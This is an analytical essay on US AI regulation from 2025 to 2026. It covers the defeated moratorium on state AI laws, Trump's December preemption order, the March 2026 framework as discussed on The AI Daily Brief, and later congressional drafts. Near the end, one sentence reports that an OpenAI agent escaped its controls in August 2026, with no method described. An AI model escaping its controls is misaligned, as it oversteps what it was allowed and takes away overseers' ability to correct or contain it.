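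Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. In Scientific American, Cameron saw a "fundamental shift" from the earlier hands-off approach. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the order as a timid step that barely changed the administration's course. CSIS analysts pointed out that even the abandoned draft had been voluntary, and they doubted that companies would behave differently. The White House denied that it was overseeing models, according to *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026).

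CSIS has the better case on the order's text alone, but events later that month favour Cameron. A request from a president is hard to refuse, even if the order says it is voluntary. On 26 June OpenAI announced that it was limiting the release of three versions of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. The AI Report wrote that OpenAI complied but objected that "this kind of government access process" should not become the long-term default. The agencies still had five weeks to finish their classified tests.

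The companies divided much as they had in 2023. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI favoured the voluntary vetting system, while Meta's Zuckerberg was among those who fought it. Anyone who believed Yann LeCun's accusation of regulatory capture in 2023 could see the same firms behind this scheme. But the scheme is poorly suited to capture, because a start-up that ignores the 2026 order breaks no law. Ng had warned in 2023 about laws that would damage open-source developers. Ng's objection would apply fully if the tests became a condition of release, as Hassett's comparison implied.

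There is no written record of Whittemore's view of the June order. The nearest evidence is two episodes from late July 2026, when the argument about open models and government control had intensified again. On 28 July he covered a coalition of large technology companies, not including Anthropic, that supported open-weight AI, and discussed how the fight might shape US policy. The next day he covered "Pacing the Frontier", a letter in which more than 1,200 AI researchers and executives asked the US government to develop the means for a coordinated slowdown, in case AI progress began to outpace society's ability to control it. The letter provoked a fierce debate, which Whittemore argued might itself be a reason for optimism.

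## What has he said about blocking state AI laws?

It is unclear what Whittemore thinks of the moratorium on state AI laws. There is no known episode about it from May to July 2025, when Congress was fighting over it, or from that November, when Republicans tried again. He publishes almost daily, so he may well have covered both attempts among his headlines. The fullest evidence is a March 2026 episode in which he went through the White House's plan to override state laws but gave no opinion on the override itself.

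### The moratorium in Congress

The proposal arrived suddenly. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, raised it in May 2025 at a hearing with Sam Altman and other technology executives, and House Republicans put a version into that year's budget bill. "We weren't talking about an AI moratorium a couple of weeks ago," the host remarked in Tech Policy Press' *Will a Moratorium on State AI Laws Advance in the US Senate?*

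The House bill would have barred states and cities from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The ban would have covered laws on chatbots and on software that helps decide who gets a job or a home, as Fortune (2025) pointed out. The House passed the bill on 22 May, and the ban was to last ten years from enactment, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *House Budget Reconciliation Bill Would Delay State AI Regulation*.

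Senate Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets a bill pass with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. Everything in a reconciliation bill has to affect federal spending or revenue, and a ban on state AI laws doesn't obviously do either. Senators got around this by tying the ban to federal broadband money, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #58* describes. A state could then keep its AI laws if it gave up the money.

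Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a compromise with Cruz under which the moratorium would last five years and apply to states that took a share of $500 million in new federal funding for AI. She then abandoned the deal, arguing that without a federal privacy law it "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025). Tennessee had passed a law the year before to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices.

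Blackburn and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, sponsored the amendment to remove the moratorium, according to Mintz's *Senate Strikes 10-Year AI State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025). The amendment passed 99 to 1 on 1 July. The margin exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium, because even Cruz voted to remove it after his deal collapsed.

Three weeks later the White House revived the funding idea in the AI Action Plan. The plan told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related money, though it also said states should remain free to pass "prudent" laws. It didn't explain how to tell a prudent law from a burdensome one.

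In the autumn, Republicans tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Several Republican governors objected. A draft executive order against state AI laws leaked on 20 November, and the White House apparently paused it while Congress failed a second time to pass preemption, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). Trump signed the final version on 11 December.

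### What the December order can do

Only Congress can override state laws, as Loeb & Loeb's *President Trump's Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence"* (2025) explains, so Trump had to use powers he already held. The order has four main parts:

- The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to identify the most burdensome state laws, and states that kept them could lose some federal broadband money.
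- The Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission were to look for ways to use their own powers against state rules.
- Trump's advisers were to draft a national law for Congress.

The lawsuits are weaker than they may sound. FGS Global's December *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025) lists as one ground that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. But in 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raise nearly all of them. Another ground is that federal law already preempts the state rules, which is hard to argue when Congress has passed so little on AI. Even so, the cost of a court fight and the possible loss of broadband money may discourage state legislatures from passing some bills, even if no judge ever rules on them.

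Some coverage made the order sound stronger than it was. PBS's *The Future of AI* (2025) said the order gave the Justice Department authority to block state laws, but the department could only ask a court to block them. An episode description for The AI Daily Brief used similar shorthand that month, referring to the "executive order blocking state AI regulation". Whittemore covered the fallout and the Republican infighting as headlines in that episode, which was mainly about a technique OpenAI had borrowed from Anthropic. The description doesn't give his opinion of the order.

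Lawyers also contradicted the order's text. Hayes, Schenck and colleagues (2025), in *White House Executive Order Creates National AI Policy, Overriding States*, told clients that state laws on children and on government use of AI were safe. But the order exempts those laws only from the bill that Trump's advisers were to propose. The task force could still sue over a child safety law, although such a case would be politically awkward.

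Opposition came from both parties. California's Democratic attorney general, Rob Bonta, criticized the order, and so did Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis.

### The March 2026 episode

The White House released its recommendations to Congress on 20 March 2026, and Whittemore covered them three days later in "The Coming AI Rules Battle". Charlie Bullock, a guest on a Consumer Finance Monitor podcast (2026), traced the recommendations back to the December order.

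He began with public opinion, citing Blue Rose Research, which tracks 39 political issues. AI ranked only 29th in importance but was rising faster than any other issue. David Shor, the firm's head of data science, connected this to economic anxiety. 61% of Americans said life had become less affordable in the past year, and 77% worried that AI would eliminate entire industries.

Blue Rose asked people what the government's priority should be as AI grows. They could choose funding new jobs and basic benefits such as healthcare, even if that limited technology companies' profits, or continuing to innovate so that America outcompeted the rest of the world. The first option won easily, but Whittemore warned that the wording was "extremely likely to get this sort of response". He was right, because only the first option offered people direct benefits, and at somebody else's expense.

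He then cited Trump voters' two-to-one preference for jobs and benefits as evidence that the issue crosses party lines, though his caution applies to that figure too. None of the results he cited concerned whether Washington or the states should regulate AI, so they don't support either side on preemption.

Next he went through the framework. The AI Daily Brief's transcript supports the following summary of its seven sections and his reactions.

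| Subject | What the White House wanted | Whittemore's reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Children | Online protections, including age verification | "Nothing particularly surprising" |
| Communities | Faster permits for AI infrastructure, action against scams, help for small businesses | Mostly "a grab bag" |
| Creators | Joint bargaining with AI companies, and protection against AI copies of a person's voice or likeness | A delicate balance on copyright, but the likeness protection "relatively uncontroversial" |
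| Free speech | Limits on federal pressure over AI content | Worried about a New York bill |
| Innovation | No new AI regulator | Sympathetic |
| Workforce | AI training in existing education programmes | Glad to see it, but found it vague |
| State laws | Preemption | No opinion given |

Whittemore called the proposal on regulators one of the "more interesting" in the framework. He reasoned that if AI is going to affect everything, existing agencies could each develop AI policy for their own field, which would avoid a "mega-agency" that had to deal with all of them. He was partly explaining the White House's thinking, but he raised no objection. The approach was the opposite of the licensing agency Altman proposed in 2023.

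He was much less impressed by the workforce section, which he called "a few hand-wavy bullet points". The White House suggested adding AI training to apprenticeships and other existing programmes, while Whittemore wanted a "mass-scale nationwide upskilling effort". He didn't explain how the government would run or pay for one, but he would probably want something close to FedEx's training, which he had praised earlier in the episode. FedEx trained all 400,000 of its employees in ways that differed by role and changed with the technology. Whittemore argued that AI was moving too fast for traditional courses and certificates.

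Whittemore criticized the New York bill more clearly than any other state proposal. It would let people sue over bad legal or medical advice from a chatbot. He thought companies would respond by giving such advice only to lawyers and doctors, and he noted that many of the best stories about AI involve people who finally understand a diagnosis or a medical bill. He said an "overly heavy-handed version" could be "extremely damaging".

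This is a reasonable worry, but it isn't an argument for preemption. Someone who dislikes a New York bill can ask the state's legislators to change it. In its episode notes, The AI Daily Brief goes further and says the framework's free speech section would "effectively prohibit" the bill. That looks like a mistake, because both recommendations in that section restrain the federal government. It is the preemption section that would threaten a New York law.

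Whittemore said the preemption section was the longest and most fully developed of the seven, then described other people's responses. Jon Schweppe, a former Trump official whose name the transcript misspells, was pleased about the protections for children. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, joked about the contest between Blackburn's "Trump AI Act" and Trump's actual framework.

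### Was the right the bigger obstacle?

Whittemore's main judgment was that the White House faced its biggest political problems, at least in some ways, on "their right flank". He cited the guest on Steve Bannon's War Room and said it was "far from clear" where the right would end up. Another sign of trouble was that Blackburn had just introduced a 291-page bill of her own, and Cruz was siding with the White House against her.

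Events of the previous year support him, since a Republican senator had brought down the moratorium and Republican governors had fought its successor. But Republicans held 53 Senate seats, so even a united party would have needed seven Democrats to end debate on an ordinary bill. Emily Wilkins, a CNBC reporter whom Whittemore quoted, similarly pointed to the need for pro-business Democrats such as Representative Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey.

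Whittemore thought those Democrats might be willing to cooperate. Gottheimer had said that the framework "still has a long way to go", which Whittemore took as more open than a flat rejection. By June the Democrat Lori Trahan had put her name to the three-year preemption draft, which lent his view some support.

### The arguments over preemption

Supporters of preemption mostly talk about the burden of differing state laws. "You can't have a patchwork of 50 states," Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio told reporters in May 2025. Andrew Ng was disappointed when the moratorium failed, and argued in *How The U.S. "One Big Beautiful Bill" Will Shape AI Regulation* (2025) that a shifting set of state laws would hamper innovation and bring lesser benefits.

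The burden would fall hardest on small companies. If complying with each state's rules cost $50,000 a year and 20 states had them, the total would be $1 million a year. That is 20% of revenue for a start-up with $5 million in revenue, but 0.002% for a company with $50 billion.

Opponents can reply that some of the best-known state laws barely touch small companies. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, puts its main duties only on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order. According to the show's notes, OpenAI and Google have said that without a federal law they could align with the approach in California and New York. The cost argument is stronger against a law like Colorado's 2024 law, which also covers businesses that use AI to make decisions about people.

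A single national law could also be expensive to comply with. The full title of Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI bill promises to end "Regulatory Interstate Chaos", according to Paul Weiss' *The Race to Regulate AI in America*. But the policy analyst Adam Thierer, in a post that Whittemore read out, predicted "compliance cost hell for small innovators" if the bill passed. So the argument against a patchwork of state laws is a case for a light national standard.

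The main argument against preemption is that Congress might remove the state rules and put nothing in their place. Jawbreaker's *The Race Against the AI Clock* reports that Dario Amodei called the ten-year ban "far too blunt an instrument" in the New York Times, because AI could change the world long before the ban expired. Gottheimer accepted preemption in principle, but only if federal law "effectively replaces what states have built". State legislatures had been active for years while Congress passed no major reforms.

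Supporters answer that states would keep their ordinary laws, such as those against fraud and discrimination, and many preemption proposals do exempt "generally applicable" laws. But experts disagree about what that phrase covers, according to LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*. Such an exemption would presumably protect a ban on hiring discrimination but not a requirement to audit AI hiring software. Whether it would protect a state discrimination law amended to mention software is much less clear.

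Each side also accuses the other of regulatory capture. In the leaked November draft, the White House blamed state laws on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy", as *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* reported. The venture capital firm a16z warns in *Catching Up on the Current Moment* that the ten biggest AI labs could shut out start-ups by getting a regulator to approve the labs' own tests. The firm invests in start-ups, so it has an interest here. Its warning applies to Washington at least as much as to the states, since ten labs would find it easier to influence one federal agency than 50 legislatures.

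Opponents say the industry wants preemption to escape rules altogether. PBS described the December order as "a big win for tech giants" and noted that David Sacks, who defended it at the signing, invests in several AI companies. The concern about Sacks is fair, but the companies weren't united. Amodei, who runs one of the largest AI developers, had publicly opposed the moratorium.

In August 2026, while covering an incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped its controls, Whittemore argued that safeguards should develop from "observed problems rather than imagined futures", according to *The AI Daily Brief*. The White House's draft order had similarly described SB 53 as resting on a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophe. However, SB 53 also requires companies to report safety incidents, which is how a government would learn about observed problems. His principle could therefore support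 part of the California law, and it doesn't settle whether states or Congress should write the rules.

### Where Congress stands in late 2026

The moratorium in the 2025 House text would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, without setting any federal safety rules in return. The Senate draft of September 2026 would also preempt state laws, but it would let the federal government block unsafe models. This change is some evidence for those who said that defeating the moratorium would push Congress towards a real standard, though the more powerful models released in 2026 probably contributed as much.

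On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and wouldn't require a licence for the outside evaluators who test models. It would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

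Anthropic may not have reversed its position. In 2025 Amodei objected to a ban on state AI laws that had no federal plan behind it, and this bill included a federal plan. But a leading developer had now drafted its own regulation in private, which was bound to revive accusations of regulatory capture.

Because Democrats won the midterms, Republicans have only a few weeks left to pass preemption on terms close to Trump's, and they would still need Democratic votes in the Senate. After that, any national standard will need support from Democrats who share Gottheimer's condition and the signature of Trump, who wants as few rules as possible.
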